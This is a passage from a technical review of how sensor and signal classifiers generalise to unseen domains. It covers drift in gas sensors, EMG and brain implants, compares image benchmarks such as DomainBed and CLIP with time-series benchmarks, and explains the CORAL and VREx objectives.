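Subtracting the baseline cannot repair a loss of sensitivity, which *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* (Schaller, Kruse and colleagues, 2025) describes as a typical result of ageing. Suppose the mean of class B falls from 2 to 1 while the mean of class A stays at 0 and the noise is unchanged. The old threshold then achieves 67% accuracy. Subtraction does not help because the baseline has not moved, and even the best new threshold, 0.5, achieves only 69%.

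Brain recordings contain both kinds of change. *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* (Wilson, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed 73 sessions over five years in which a participant moved a computer cursor using electrodes implanted in the motor cortex. The decoder predicts the cursor's velocity instead of a class, so the paper measures its success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse. In one example, the neurons' average firing rates had shifted, and correcting the averages raised R² from −0.21 to 0.23. In another, the neurons had begun responding to different directions of movement, and R² was −0.016 after correcting the averages but 0.53 with a newly fitted decoder.

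Average firing rates can shift within minutes, whereas preferred directions usually take days to change. Wilson and colleagues fitted decoders to different data and found that the typical angle between the decoders' weights was 41 degrees within a session and 71 degrees after one to two weeks. The median R² fell from 0.39 to 0.21.

### Muscle and speech signals on another day

Another problem with skin electrodes is that people take them off. Odeyemi and Zhang (2026) measured the effect in *Recognition and Label-Free Adaptation Across Recording Sessions in Surface-EMG Gesture Decoding*, using electromyography (EMG), which records electrical activity in muscles. Ten people each wore 16 electrodes around the forearm while performing seven grips and resting. They repeated the session on another day with the electrodes re-attached.

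A neural network trained on the first day's session had an F1 score of 97.8% on held-out repetitions from that session and 68.8% on the second day's session. The score of a simpler linear classifier, fitted separately to each person, fell from 86.1% to 54.0%. The network's scores on the second day ranged from 44.6% to 90.7% across the ten people, so the average is a poor predictor of how well it would work for any one user.

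Little of this loss comes from a simple change of baseline or scale. The network already normalised each electrode's signal by its running mean and variance, and removing that step increased the drop only from 29.0 to 29.6 points. Odeyemi and Zhang also adjusted the network's internal features on the second day to match the means and variances of the first. This helped all ten people, but by an average of only 2.9 points, or a tenth of the loss. They correctly point out that one labelled repetition of each gesture gives about the same gain, but this mostly reflects how little one repetition helps.

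Signals from implanted electrodes also drift, even though the electrodes stay in place. In *Decoding the decoder*, Olak, Boccato and Ferrante (2026) used recordings from a participant with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, who attempted to speak 12,100 sentences over 24 recording days. A network converted the brain activity into speech sounds and words. The best version got 14.3% of the speech sounds wrong when its training data included all 24 days.

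Olak and colleagues then trained the network on only the first 21 days and tested it on the last three, using the calibration from day 21. Error rates were about 6 points higher than for a network trained and calibrated on all the days, and the difference grew to between 10 and 13 points as the time gap increased. Three days are too few to establish a trend, but the size of the loss is still informative because the researchers had already removed shifts in each channel's mean and variance by standardising it within each recording block. The missing training days mattered more than the outdated calibration, since reusing the calibration from day 21 raised the error rate by at most about 2 points when the training data included the last three days.

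### Gas sensors over three years

The standard dataset for slow drift is the Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset, collected by Vergara and colleagues. It contains 13,910 recordings of six gases, made with 16 metal-oxide sensors over 36 months and divided into ten chronological batches. The researchers paused recording for five months to let contamination build up on the sensors.

Schaller and colleagues tested several classifiers on it in two ways. In ten-fold cross-validation, they split all the recordings into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine, so recordings from every period could appear in both the training and test sets. In the chronological test, they trained on batches 1 to 5, which cover the first 16 months, and tested on batches 6 to 10. These are the F1 scores.

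| Classifier | Cross-validation | Train on early batches, test on later ones |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Support vector machine | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| Logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Decision tree | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Automatically tuned ensemble | 0.99 | 0.76 |

The two columns differ in more than drift. The classifiers were trained on 3,633 recordings in the chronological test and about 12,500 in cross-validation. The mixture of gases also changes, since one of the six is absent from three of the ten batches, as the figures in *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026) imply. The random forest's 42-point fall therefore probably overstates the effect of sensor ageing. The ensemble's score of 0.76 shows that much of the loss depends on the choice of classifier.

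The same 2026 paper trained classifiers on nine of the batches and tested them on the remaining one, with an accuracy of 85% to 89%. This result is not directly comparable with the previous one, because the classifiers had to distinguish only five gases at a time and the measure was accuracy instead of F1. But we should still expect the better result. A classifier in real use can learn only from earlier recordings, while for most choices of the held-out batch, the training data here also include later ones. The classifier has therefore seen both less and more drift than it meets in the test.

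### Why some systems appear not to drift

Some systems work for months without an obvious decline. In *Longevity of continuous prosthetic finger control using implanted electromyographic signals without recalibration* (Lee, Cubillos and colleagues, 2026), a monkey and a person with an amputation controlled virtual fingers through electrodes implanted in their arm muscles. Performance did not decline significantly over 148 days for the monkey or 283 days for the person. The signals changed from day to day, but the users adapted their muscle activity to suit the unchanged decoder.

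This was possible because they could see the fingers move and correct their mistakes. Someone wearing a sleep monitor or step counter gets no such feedback, and wouldn't change their gait to help the classifier anyway. With only one monkey and one person, a modest decline could also have gone unnoticed.

Other systems keep working because they continue to learn. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man with paralysis who used a speech implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months. According to the review *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), the home system recalibrates in the background, and an earlier account of its updates describes training on sentences the user has confirmed as correct by eye tracking. Its long use is therefore not evidence that a fixed classifier would have lasted.

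Another review, *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), separates these two kinds of stability. It includes a case of the stronger kind, in which a participant with electrodes on the surface of the brain controlled computer applications for three months with an unchanged classifier. Drift is therefore faster in some settings than in others. Wilson and colleagues note that surface electrodes tend to be more stable than those inserted into the brain, partly because each one records the summed activity of many thousands of neurons, although this also makes the signal less detailed.

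### Nonstationarity inside the window

In *Phase-driven Domain Generalizable Learning for Nonstationary Time Series*, Mohapatra, Wang and Zhu (2024) tested whether signals that vary more within each window are harder to classify in a new domain. They changed the length of the sequences in HHAR, the phone and watch dataset, to vary this nonstationarity. As it increased, the accuracy of BCResNet, an existing network designed for audio, fell clearly on unseen domains, while the accuracy of their own method, PhASER, held steady.

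They measured nonstationarity with the augmented Dickey-Fuller (ADF) statistic. To calculate it, one fits the equation

Δx_t = c + γ x_{t−1} + Σ φ_i Δx_{t−i} + e_t

where Δx_t is the change from the previous reading to the current one, c is a constant, the sum covers a few earlier changes, and e_t is noise. If γ is negative, a high reading tends to be followed by a fall, so the signal keeps returning to its mean. If γ is zero, nothing pulls it back and it can wander off indefinitely, a condition called a unit root. The statistic is the estimate of γ divided by its standard error. A strongly negative value is evidence against a unit root, and values above roughly −2.9 are compatible with one at the usual 5% significance level. Mohapatra and colleagues average the statistic over channels and recordings and treat higher values as more nonstationary.

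The experiment is hard to interpret because changing the sequence length also changes other things. Longer sequences are more likely to include a change of activity, and the same recordings yield fewer of them for training. Shorter sequences contain fewer steps, so they provide less evidence about how the person is moving. The length also changes the share of the input that the network's filters cover.

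Sequence length also affects the statistic. For a simple stationary signal in which each reading equals 0.9 times the previous one plus noise, the expected statistic is about −√(n × 0.1/1.9) for n readings. For the same process, that is −2.6 with 128 readings and −5.2 with 512. Shortening the sequences can therefore raise the statistic even if the signal hasn't changed. If the statistic rises even though the sequences are longer, the signal must contain slower variation that the short sequences missed.

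Comparing datasets gives little support to the idea that the ADF statistic predicts difficulty. The table lists average ADF values from Mohapatra and colleagues alongside BCResNet's accuracy on unseen people.

| Dataset | ADF statistic | Accuracy on unseen people |
|---|---|---|
| WISDM (activities) | −0.78 | 79% |
| HHAR (activities) | −1.74 | 70% |
| UCI-HAR (activities) | −2.58 | 80% |
| Sleep stages from scalp electrodes | −3.7 | 80% |
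| Hand gestures from EMG | −33.14 | 64% |

The most stationary dataset has the lowest accuracy, and the most nonstationary one has close to the highest. The tasks differ in other ways, so stationarity and accuracy may still be linked within a single dataset. But the comparison shows that the stationarity statistic measures something other than drift. A muscle signal looks very stationary within a window because it oscillates rapidly around a constant mean, but Odeyemi and Zhang's network lost 29 points when people re-attached the electrodes on another day.

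### Why time-based domains are awkward

To test for drift, researchers have to divide time into domains, and the result depends on how they divide it. Suppose a sensor's baseline rises steadily from 0 to 2 over a year. Two half-year domains have average baselines of 0.5 and 1.5, a difference of 1. If we divide the same year into months, neighbouring domains differ by only 0.17, while the first and last differ by 1.83, even though the sensor's behaviour is the same. When the domains are separate devices or people, the boundaries at least match real divisions.

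Data from different stretches of time are also not independent. The last window before the boundary between training and test data may be almost identical to the first window after it, and if the windows overlap, the two may even share readings. Unless the researcher leaves a gap at the boundary, the test then partly measures how well the classifier has memorised its training data.

Dependence also reduces the amount of information in a recording. If a feature has a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring windows, and the correlation fades geometrically with distance, 1,000 windows determine its mean only about as precisely as 53 independent ones. Wu and colleagues explain that the usual guarantees for learning assume independent examples, and that researchers have extended them to time series by assuming "mixing", where dependence fades as the time gap grows. The resulting limits on the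 error also include a term for the difference between the past and future distributions, which nobody can measure in advance.

Leave-one-domain-out testing that holds out June and trains on both May and July is easier than predicting July from the months before it. Whether the future resembles the past depends on the cause of the drift. A year of recordings covers both cold and warm weather, so next winter will probably look like the last one. Ageing does not repeat like the seasons, so it can take a sensor outside the range of the training data. If the baseline rises by 0.1 a month, it will have risen by 1.2 after a year of data collection and by a total of 2.4 a year later.

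### Can one session stand in for months?

Many datasets have no recordings made months apart, which is one reason to treat segments of single recordings as domains, as HAROOD does. Lu and colleagues took four such domains from each of three datasets: EMG recordings of gestures, the activity dataset PAMAP2, and WESAD, which contains physiological signals for recognising emotions.

Lu and colleagues measured the distance between domains by the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are identical. After they scaled all signals to a common range, time segments were further apart on average than groups of people in all three datasets, for example 0.316 against 0.177 for EMG. With standardised signals, this held for EMG and WESAD but not for PAMAP2.

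Volunteers in a laboratory often perform their tasks in a fixed order, so an early and a late segment may contain different mixtures of activities. These distances don't distinguish a change in activities from fatigue or a slipping strap, so they aren't evidence of strong drift.

Splitting up a session is therefore a useful test of changes that occur within hours, but it cannot test months of drift. The electrodes stay on the same patch of skin, the sensor hardly ages, and the season doesn't change. *Uncertainty-Aware Single-Channel Surface EMG Classification for Low-Resource Hand Gesture Recognition* acknowledges this limitation in its own single-session data, and lists electrode displacement, muscle fatigue and long-term variability as problems for practical use. To find out whether a wristband will still work after a year, its designers need to train the classifier on early recordings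 and test it on much later ones, from people who have taken the wristband off and put it back on many times in between.

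## Why do results from image benchmarks carry over poorly to signals?

Most methods for coping with unseen domains come from image recognition, where researchers first tested them. The standard benchmark is DomainBed, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced in 2020 with seven datasets. Each dataset shows the same classes of object under several conditions. PACS, for example, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven classes, including dogs, guitars and houses. A network trains on three of these styles and is tested on the fourth.

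Two of the seven datasets are artificial and contain rotated or coloured handwritten digits. The table describes the other five. The counts come from *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The last column gives the accuracy of ordinary training (ERM) on held-out domains in DomainBed.

| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes | ERM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
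| PACS | Photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches | 9,991 | 7 | 85.7% |
| VLCS | Four collections of photographs | 10,729 | 5 | 77.4% |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product pictures, photographs | 15,588 | 65 | 67.5% |
| Terra Incognita | Wildlife cameras at four locations | 24,788 | 10 | 47.2% |
| DomainNet | Six styles, from photographs to quick drawings | 586,575 | 345 | 41.2% |

### How ordinary training matched the specialised methods

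Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ERM with eight specialised methods and gave them all the same advantages. Except on the digits, every method started from the same pretrained network, or backbone. This was ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network already trained to classify ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs. Every method also used the same augmentations: random crops, mirror images, altered colours and, one time in ten, conversion to grey. They tried 20 random settings for each method and test domain and repeated the whole study three times, which meant training 45,900 networks.

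ERM averaged 67.0% over the seven datasets. The best specialised method, CORAL, which matches the mean and covariance of the network's features across domains, averaged 67.2%. ERM also beat the best previously published scores on four datasets, including PACS (85.7% against 84.5%). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that the larger network, the augmentations and careful tuning explain these gains, and they acknowledge that other methods might improve with the same changes.

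The backbone and the augmentations work because the data are images, so a designer who applies the same method to sensor signals has to find replacements for both.

### A backbone that has already seen photographs

Yu and colleagues measured how much of the accuracy comes from the pretrained backbone by comparing full training with training only the last layer, which leaves the ImageNet features unchanged. On Office-Home, training only the last layer gave 67.9% and full training gave 65.5%. On PACS, the result depended on the target. With photographs as the target, last-layer training scored 97.7% and full training scored 97.4%. With sketches, which resemble ImageNet least, last-layer training scored 45.9% and full training scored 77.1%.

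So when the test images look like ImageNet, the source domains add little to what the backbone already provides. Yu and colleagues regard this as a leak of information about the target. Full training on a few thousand images can also damage good features, which may explain part of the result, but another of their experiments supports their interpretation. With a backbone pretrained on ImageNet's images without the labels, full training scored 57.3% on Office-Home, about eight points lower than with the backbone pretrained with labels.

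*NICO++* (2022), which introduced a benchmark of objects in different surroundings, raises the same concern about backgrounds, since ImageNet contains so many of them. The paper also reports that ERM and most specialised methods still worked when the network started from random weights. However, NICO++ is a fairly large dataset, and according to Yu and colleagues, PACS and VLCS are too small for training from random weights.

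When Gagnon-Audet and colleagues published WOODS in 2022, nobody had yet built large pretrained models for time series. Classifiers that read sensor signals therefore had to learn from a handful of source domains what image classifiers had already learned in pretraining. This gap comes from a difference in the available data and could shrink as sensor collections grow.

### What CLIP had seen before the test

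Larger backbones make prior exposure a bigger problem. OpenAI's CLIP (2021), which learned to match web images with their captions, recognises objects in drawings and paintings far better than networks trained only on ImageNet. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) investigated how much of this ability comes from drawings and paintings in the training data.

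They began with LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images, and removed near-duplicates, which left about 200 million. They then labelled 19,000 of these by hand as natural if the texture was fine and realistic, or as renditions if it was flat or simplified. A third label covered mixtures and doubtful cases. Classifiers trained on these labels sorted the rest, with thresholds strict enough that about 98% of the images accepted into a group belonged there. This produced 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. The team cleaned the test sets the same way, because several contained both kinds.

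Finally, they trained CLIP models from scratch on different sets of 57 million images and measured their accuracy on the cleaned tests.

| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million of them replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on the random sample. The ratio between the two accuracies stayed much the same for training sets of 4 to 57 million images, so more photographs probably wouldn't close the gap. The true effect may be slightly larger, because at 98% precision roughly a million of the "natural" images could be something else. Still, 17.8% accuracy is far better than guessing among hundreds of classes, so the model did transfer some knowledge from photographs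 to drawings.

In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the existing CLIP model on ImageNet, because retraining it from scratch takes a lot of compute. They then tested it on 33 datasets, scored by their distance from ImageNet. The more distant the dataset, the less the fine-tuning helped (correlation −0.76). On the most distant ones, every method that adjusted all the weights did worse than the original CLIP.

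This score combines unfamiliar images with unfamiliar class names, and the image part on its own had a correlation of only −0.10. Much of the decline may therefore come from the unfamiliar class names. Sensor tests with a fixed list of activities don't introduce new class names.

Son and colleagues also tried to remove one benchmark, DomainNet, from what CLIP had learned. They trained the model until its features no longer distinguished DomainNet's images from random noise, while using other captioned pictures to preserve its general abilities. Accuracy on DomainNet's sketches fell from 57.9% to 45.5%, and average accuracy on the 33 datasets fell from 51.1% to 45.5%. Training this altered model on ImageNet then raised its ImageNet accuracy from 48.8% to 69.8% but lowered its average on the 33 datasets to 43.6%. The removal was rather imprecise, since accuracy on DomainNet's ordinary photographs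 also dropped by seven points, so the altered model only approximates one that never saw the domain.

Both studies undermine a common comparison between image and sensor classifiers. CLIP's training data contained millions of renditions, so testing it on sketches is close to an in-distribution test. A network trained on four devices and tested on a fifth was trained on no data from that fifth device. A fairer comparison is with the CLIP model trained only on natural images, which classified renditions poorly.

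The studies also suggest that if CLIP does well because its training images are varied, pretraining on a huge collection of wrist recordings should help more with a new watch than with a sensor on the shin. In the image experiment, adding variety by replacing 13 million natural images with renditions lowered the score on natural images by less than one point.

### Style, content and shared frequencies

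In a picture, the misleading part often occupies its own region. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues repeat the well-known example of a network that recognises cows by green pasture and camels by sand. Anyone looking at the pictures can spot the problem, and a program can cut the animal out of its background. The researchers argue that this often can't be done with signals, because the informative and misleading parts are mixed together.

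Suppose a walker's steps shake the wrist at 4 cycles per second with an amplitude of 1 m/s², and a loose watch strap swings in time with them and adds 0.5 m/s². The accelerometer records one oscillation of 1.5 m/s². A person with a tight strap and a heavier step could produce the same recording. A filter can't separate the strap's motion from the step's, because both affect the same axis at the same frequency.

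Some image methods break a picture into spatial frequencies and exchange the strengths of these frequencies with those of another picture. This changes the style but mostly preserves the outlines, which depend on how the frequencies line up, or their phase. On the activity dataset WISDM, Mohapatra and colleagues trained one network on only the strengths, which reached 81% accuracy, and another on only the phases, which reached 62%. Exchanging the strengths between two walkers' signals would therefore alter much of the information about the activity. The comparison with images isn't exact, because the researchers calculated the strengths over short stretches of signal, which preserves some of the timing.

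Mixing of this kind makes the problem harder to repair, but ERM can fail without it, as it does on two artificial datasets with matching designs. In the signal version, from WOODS, every signal contains one low and one high frequency, and the task is to assign one of two labels. The high frequency agrees with the label 75% of the time in every domain. The low frequency agrees 80% or 90% of the time in the training domains but only 10% in the test domain. ERM relies on the low frequency, the stronger clue in training, and labels 9.9% of test signals correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. In the image version, DomainBed's coloured digits, colour is the unreliable clue and ERM gets 10.0% right.

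Colour is easy to remove from a digit, and a simple filter removes the low frequency from a signal, but classifiers trained with ERM still relied on the misleading clue in both cases. Separable features help only if the designer already knows which one to discard.

### Augmentations that change the label

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as a way of removing features. A network trained on the same dog in random colours can't rely on colour, which helps if the domains differ in colour. The label stays correct because a recoloured or mirrored dog is still a dog.

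Many of the corresponding changes to a signal are riskier. A recording of someone sitting down, played backwards, looks much like a recording of someone standing up. Doubling the amplitude of a recorded stroll makes it resemble a run. Some stages of sleep are recognisable by short bursts of brain activity, and a random crop can remove the burst while keeping the label. Mohapatra and colleagues warn that altering the shape of a waveform is harmful in physiological signals and that slicing is unsuitable for periodic ones, but this is a general caution and they do not measure the harm.

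Some augmentations are unsuitable for images too. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, and DomainBed uses no augmentation on its digits, partly because rotating them in training would defeat the purpose of the rotation test. But someone designing augmentations for images can look at a few altered pictures and see whether the labels still hold. For signals, the designer needs a model of the movement and the sensor, such as the one Oishi and colleagues used to simulate changes in people's joints.

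### Few domains and repeated people

Image benchmarks have hardly more domains than sensor datasets, although researchers often blame the small number of domains in sensor data for the poor carry-over. The five image datasets in the table have four to six domains each, and the four sensor datasets in WOODS have three to five. The image datasets are not always large, either. PACS has about 2,500 pictures per domain, and the Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset, with 13,910 recordings, is larger than PACS as a whole.

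A more convincing difference is that examples in signal datasets are less independent than those in image benchmarks. Two photographs of dogs usually show different dogs, whereas all the windows in HHAR, the phone and watch dataset, come from nine people, and neighbouring windows are much alike. Recording the same volunteers for longer adds windows but few new ways of walking, which may be why extra labels soon stopped helping Cai and colleagues.

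The HHAR test is also easier because the same nine people appear on both sides of the split. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built the rotated digits, they put each digit image in only one domain, because they considered reuse a leak of test data.

Small domains also do less harm to an image network because its backbone has already learned general features from other data. For signal classifiers, the lack of data and the lack of a pretrained backbone are therefore largely the same disadvantage.

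### Labels that people cannot check by eye

Mayilvahanan and colleagues could sort 19,000 images by hand because a person sees immediately whether a picture is a photograph or a drawing. A person can't judge a plot of six sensor channels at a glance. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues print two signals from their artificial dataset with different low frequencies and admit that the two are hard to tell apart by eye. Labels in activity recognition usually come from the recording protocol or an observer, so if a volunteer started walking five seconds late, nobody would notice by browsing through the windows.

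The contrast between images and signals has exceptions. Trained technicians label sleep stages by reading the traces. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) discusses ImageNet-V2, a later imitation of ImageNet. People can see almost no difference between the two sets, yet networks lose accuracy on the newer one.

Data that people cannot read by eye mainly hinder the researcher, because wrong labels, wrong units and misleading clues are harder to find. These problems can lower or inflate accuracy. The classifier does not necessarily have less information, since a network can use differences in frequency that a person looking at a plot would miss.

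### Change within a single domain

A sensor recording can change while it is being made, whereas a photograph captures one moment and the photographs in a domain have no order. *Position: Universal Time Series Foundation Models Rest on a Category Error* (2026) notes that the usual normalisation reduces changes in mean and variance but can't handle changes in pattern.

This also affects methods that make features agree across domains, such as CORAL. *Rethinking Time Series Domain Generalization via Structure-Stratified Calibration* (2026) points out that these methods assume the domains are comparable throughout. If two recordings come from processes with different dynamics, forcing their features to agree can match unrelated windows and lower accuracy. That is plausible for a healthy gait and a shuffle behind a walking frame, for example, although photographs and sketches could raise a similar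 problem.

A controlled comparison in WOODS gives no sign that changes within a recording are inherently harder to handle than differences between recordings. Each short video shows four coloured digits in sequence, and from the second digit onwards the network must decide whether the sum of the current digit and the previous one is odd or even. Colour is again an unreliable clue. Its reliability differs between videos in the first version of the task and changes from frame to frame within every video in the second. ERM scored about 10% on the test domain in both. Even when the researchers chose models by their accuracy on the test domain, the best method scored 52.7% in the first version and 50.6% in the second, barely above guessing.

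The scores are so low that the experiment was unlikely to reveal a difference. The changes also occur at the same known moments in every video. When an electrode dries out, there are no such known moments, and not knowing when the signal changes is probably a greater obstacle than the change itself.

### Benchmarks that isolate one kind of shift

Another structural difference concerns the mixture of shifts. Ye and colleagues distinguish two kinds, using features z that do not determine the label. Let p(z) be the distribution of such a feature in training and q(z) its distribution in the test. Diversity shift comes from the set S of feature values that occur in only one of the two:

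D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

Correlation shift comes from the set T of values that occur in both but have a different relation to the label y:

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz

Both measures lie between 0 and 1. Suppose red and green digits are equally common in training and in the test, so there is no diversity shift. If colour predicts the label 85% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test, the conditional probabilities differ by 0.75 for each of the two labels, and the correlation shift is ½ × (0.75 + 0.75) = 0.75. Cartoons, by contrast, create mainly diversity shift, because their flat colouring hardly occurs in photographs.

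Ye and colleagues estimated diversity shift and correlation shift for a range of image datasets and found that most of them are dominated by one kind. Most specialised methods beat ERM on at most one of the two groups of datasets. A change of phone position probably combines both kinds of shift. Moving the phone from a trouser pocket to a waist bag produces unfamiliar waveforms, which is diversity shift, and it also changes the relationship between a flat, motionless phone and the user's posture, which is correlation shift. A designer who picks a method because it did well on PACS has tested it on only one of these kinds of shift.

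### Are signals harder?

Mohapatra and colleagues write that standard methods have shown a significant performance gap on time series compared with visual data. One of the two works they cite for this is WOODS, which contains no still photographs and so can't establish this gap on its own. The claim is also ambiguous. It could mean that time series show a larger generalisation gap, lower accuracy on unseen domains, smaller gains over ERM or less help from pretraining, and any of these can occur without the others.

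Two further image studies help show the size of the gap. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) divides DomainBed's images by how well pretraining has already matched them to their labels, and tests CLIPood, a method for adapting CLIP. In *LAION-C* (2025), Li, Klein and colleagues designed six distortions so artificial that they should be rare even among web images. One covers the photograph with stickers, and another rebuilds it as a mosaic of smaller pictures. The table also includes the sign-language videos from WOODS, which are time series but also a vision task.

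| Image or video test | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP trained on natural images, tested on renditions | 39.7% | 17.8% | 21.9 |
| CLIPood on images that match the pretraining well or poorly | 84.7% | 57.1% | 27.6 |
| Sign-language videos with new signers | 86.6% | 53.4% | 33.2 |
| Large CLIP-based network on six distortions, averaged | 99.8% | 57.2% | 42.6 |

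The gaps on the four sensor datasets in WOODS were between 5 and 12 points, and Odeyemi and Zhang's muscle classifier lost 29 points on another day. Measured in points, the image gaps are at least as large. But this selection of image results favours large gaps. Li and colleagues adjusted their distortions until either people or a modern network failed on the hardest versions, and the images that match the pretraining poorly may simply be harder to classify.

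The ranking also depends on whether the loss is measured in accuracy points or as a relative increase in error. The natural-image CLIP loses 22 points on renditions, and accuracy on HHAR falls by 9 points on unseen devices. But the error rate rises by about a third for CLIP, from 60% to 82%, and more than doubles for HHAR. Starting accuracy limits the loss in points, since a classifier that starts at 40% can lose at most 40.

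The benchmarks also don't show that classifiers are less accurate on unseen domains when they read signals instead of images. ERM averages 63.8% on the five datasets of photographs and drawings in DomainBed and 69.7% on the four sensor datasets in WOODS. These averages aren't comparable, because a random guess is right 0.3% of the time among DomainNet's 345 classes and 17% of the time among HHAR's six activities. The image dataset PACS and the sensor dataset HHAR have similar numbers of classes, and ERM scores nearly the same on them, 85.7% and 84.4%. But PACS tests a change such as photographs to sketches, while HHAR tests a change from one phone to another, and only the image network has a pretrained backbone.

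A difference of a few points between results on pictures and on accelerometer data is not evidence that one is harder, because two teams can differ by as much with the same method on the same pictures. When Ye and colleagues ran ERM on PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita, their scores were 4.2, 4.2 and 4.6 points below those in DomainBed.

The best specialised method gained only 0.2 points over ERM on average in DomainBed and about half a point on the four sensor datasets in WOODS.

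Pretraining did give images a clear advantage, at least in 2022. CLIP and ImageNet backbones raised scores on image benchmarks, and sensor researchers had nothing similar. But part of the improvement came from exposure to the test domains during pretraining. The advantage shows that the web contains more pictures than accelerometer recordings, which is a practical difficulty for sensor designers but little evidence about the signals themselves.

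### Large gaps in vision and exact transformations for sensors

Out-of-distribution generalisation is also unsolved in image recognition. In the DomainBed paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz questioned whether anyone should expect a network trained on photographs to classify cartoons at all, and noted that a developer who wanted this would collect some cartoons. Terra Incognita is a more realistic test, with the same kinds of animals at a new camera location, and ERM classified fewer than half of them correctly.

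The experiments with distortions are more favourable to vision models. Li and colleagues tested 19 people in a laboratory and 58 vision models on the distorted images. The best models clearly beat the best person on three of the six distortions and performed about as well as people on the other three. Exposure during training can't easily explain this, because the distortions were new. When Li and colleagues trained one network on the distortions, its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%, so the images contained enough information to recover most of the missing accuracy.

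Sensor researchers can run the second check by training on labelled target data, but they rarely have a useful human score to compare with. When an activity recogniser reaches 48% on an unseen body position, they therefore find it harder to tell whether the network is poor or the task is nearly impossible.

One clear advantage of sensors is that physics describes some of their shifts exactly. If a three-axis accelerometer records y, an ideal one in the same place, turned by any rotation matrix Q, would have recorded Qy. A designer can therefore use a single recorded walk to calculate correctly labelled recordings for a thousand phone orientations. Changes of units, offset, scale and sampling rate have similar formulas.

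No formula turns a photograph of a dog into a cartoon of the same dog, so Son and colleagues used one AI model to list 512 styles and another to generate eight pictures in each, without class labels.

The advantage applies only to changes in the sensor, such as a turned or badly calibrated phone, and not to a new body position or a new wearer. Training on random rotations also makes the network insensitive to orientation, even though orientation may be what distinguishes lying from standing.

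## Do training objectives designed for unseen domains beat ordinary training?

Random rotations prepare a network for a change that the designer has foreseen. When nobody knows what will change, the source domains may still offer a hint, because a feature that behaves differently on two phones in the training data will probably behave differently again on a third. Several training objectives build on this idea. Most of them add a penalty to the average risk:

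minimise over f: (1/m) Σ_d R_d(f) + λ P(f)

Here m is the number of source domains, R_d(f) is the risk in domain d, P(f) measures some kind of disagreement between the domains, and λ is the weight of the penalty. With λ = 0 and domains of equal size, this is ERM.

### Matching the features: CORAL

CORAL compares the features that the network computes in one of its last layers. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, calculate the covariance matrix of these d features in each of two domains, C₁ and C₂, and penalise the difference:

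P = ‖C₁ − C₂‖² / (4d²)

The numerator is the sum of the squared differences between matching entries. If the only feature has a standard deviation of 2 on one phone and 1 on another, the variances are 4 and 1 and the penalty is 9/4 = 2.25. A network that gives every window the same features would make the penalty zero, so Sun and Saenko also train on the classification loss. They set λ so that the two terms are about equal by the end of training.

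The method was designed for domain adaptation, where unlabelled target data are available. On pictures of office objects from Amazon, a digital camera and a webcam, it raised average accuracy from 70.1% to 72.1%. An unseen domain has no target data available to match, so researchers running the benchmarks apply the penalty between source domains and hope that the target's features will match too.

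CORAL assumes that good features have the same distribution everywhere, and label shift breaks this assumption. A feature that is 1 for walking and 0 for sitting separates the two activities perfectly, but its variance is 0.09 for an office worker who walks 10% of the time and 0.25 for a postal worker who walks 50% of the time, so CORAL penalises it. Designers can avoid this among the source domains by drawing equal numbers of windows of each activity from each domain.

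Matching features can also hide a concept shift. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) states that CORAL captures only second-order statistics. Suppose a feature is +1 for sitting and −1 for standing when the phone is in a trouser pocket, and the reverse when it is in a waist bag. If each position has equal numbers of both activities, the feature's mean and variance are the same in both positions, so the CORAL penalty is zero even though the feature's relationship to the activity has reversed.

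### Equalising the risk: VREx and IRM

Variance risk extrapolation (VREx) compares how well the classifier does in each domain. Its penalty is the variance of the risks:

P = Var(R_1, …, R_m)

Suppose a misleading feature gives error rates of 10% and 20% in two source domains, while a stable feature gives 25% in both. ERM selects the misleading feature because its average error is lower, at 15%. VREx adds a penalty of λ times the variance of the error rates, which is 0.0025 for the misleading feature and zero for the stable one. When λ is above 40, 0.15 + 0.0025λ exceeds 0.25, so VREx selects the stable feature, which has a higher average training error but equal errors in both domains.

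*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) justifies equalising risks across the source domains by assuming that the target differs from the sources in the same ways as they differ from one another, but perhaps by more. If the error rises from 10% in the first domain to 20% in the second, one more step in that direction gives 30%, whereas a classifier with equal risks has no such trend to continue.

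VREx's weakness is that it treats all domains as equally difficult. In HHAR, the phone and watch dataset, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues trained a network on all five devices. Its accuracy was 98% to 99% on the three phones, 90.1% on the LG watch and 80.6% on the Samsung watch. If the watches' signals are simply noisier, VREx can equalise the risks only by doing worse on the phones. According to the 2020 paper, the method can't distinguish underfitting from noise in the data.

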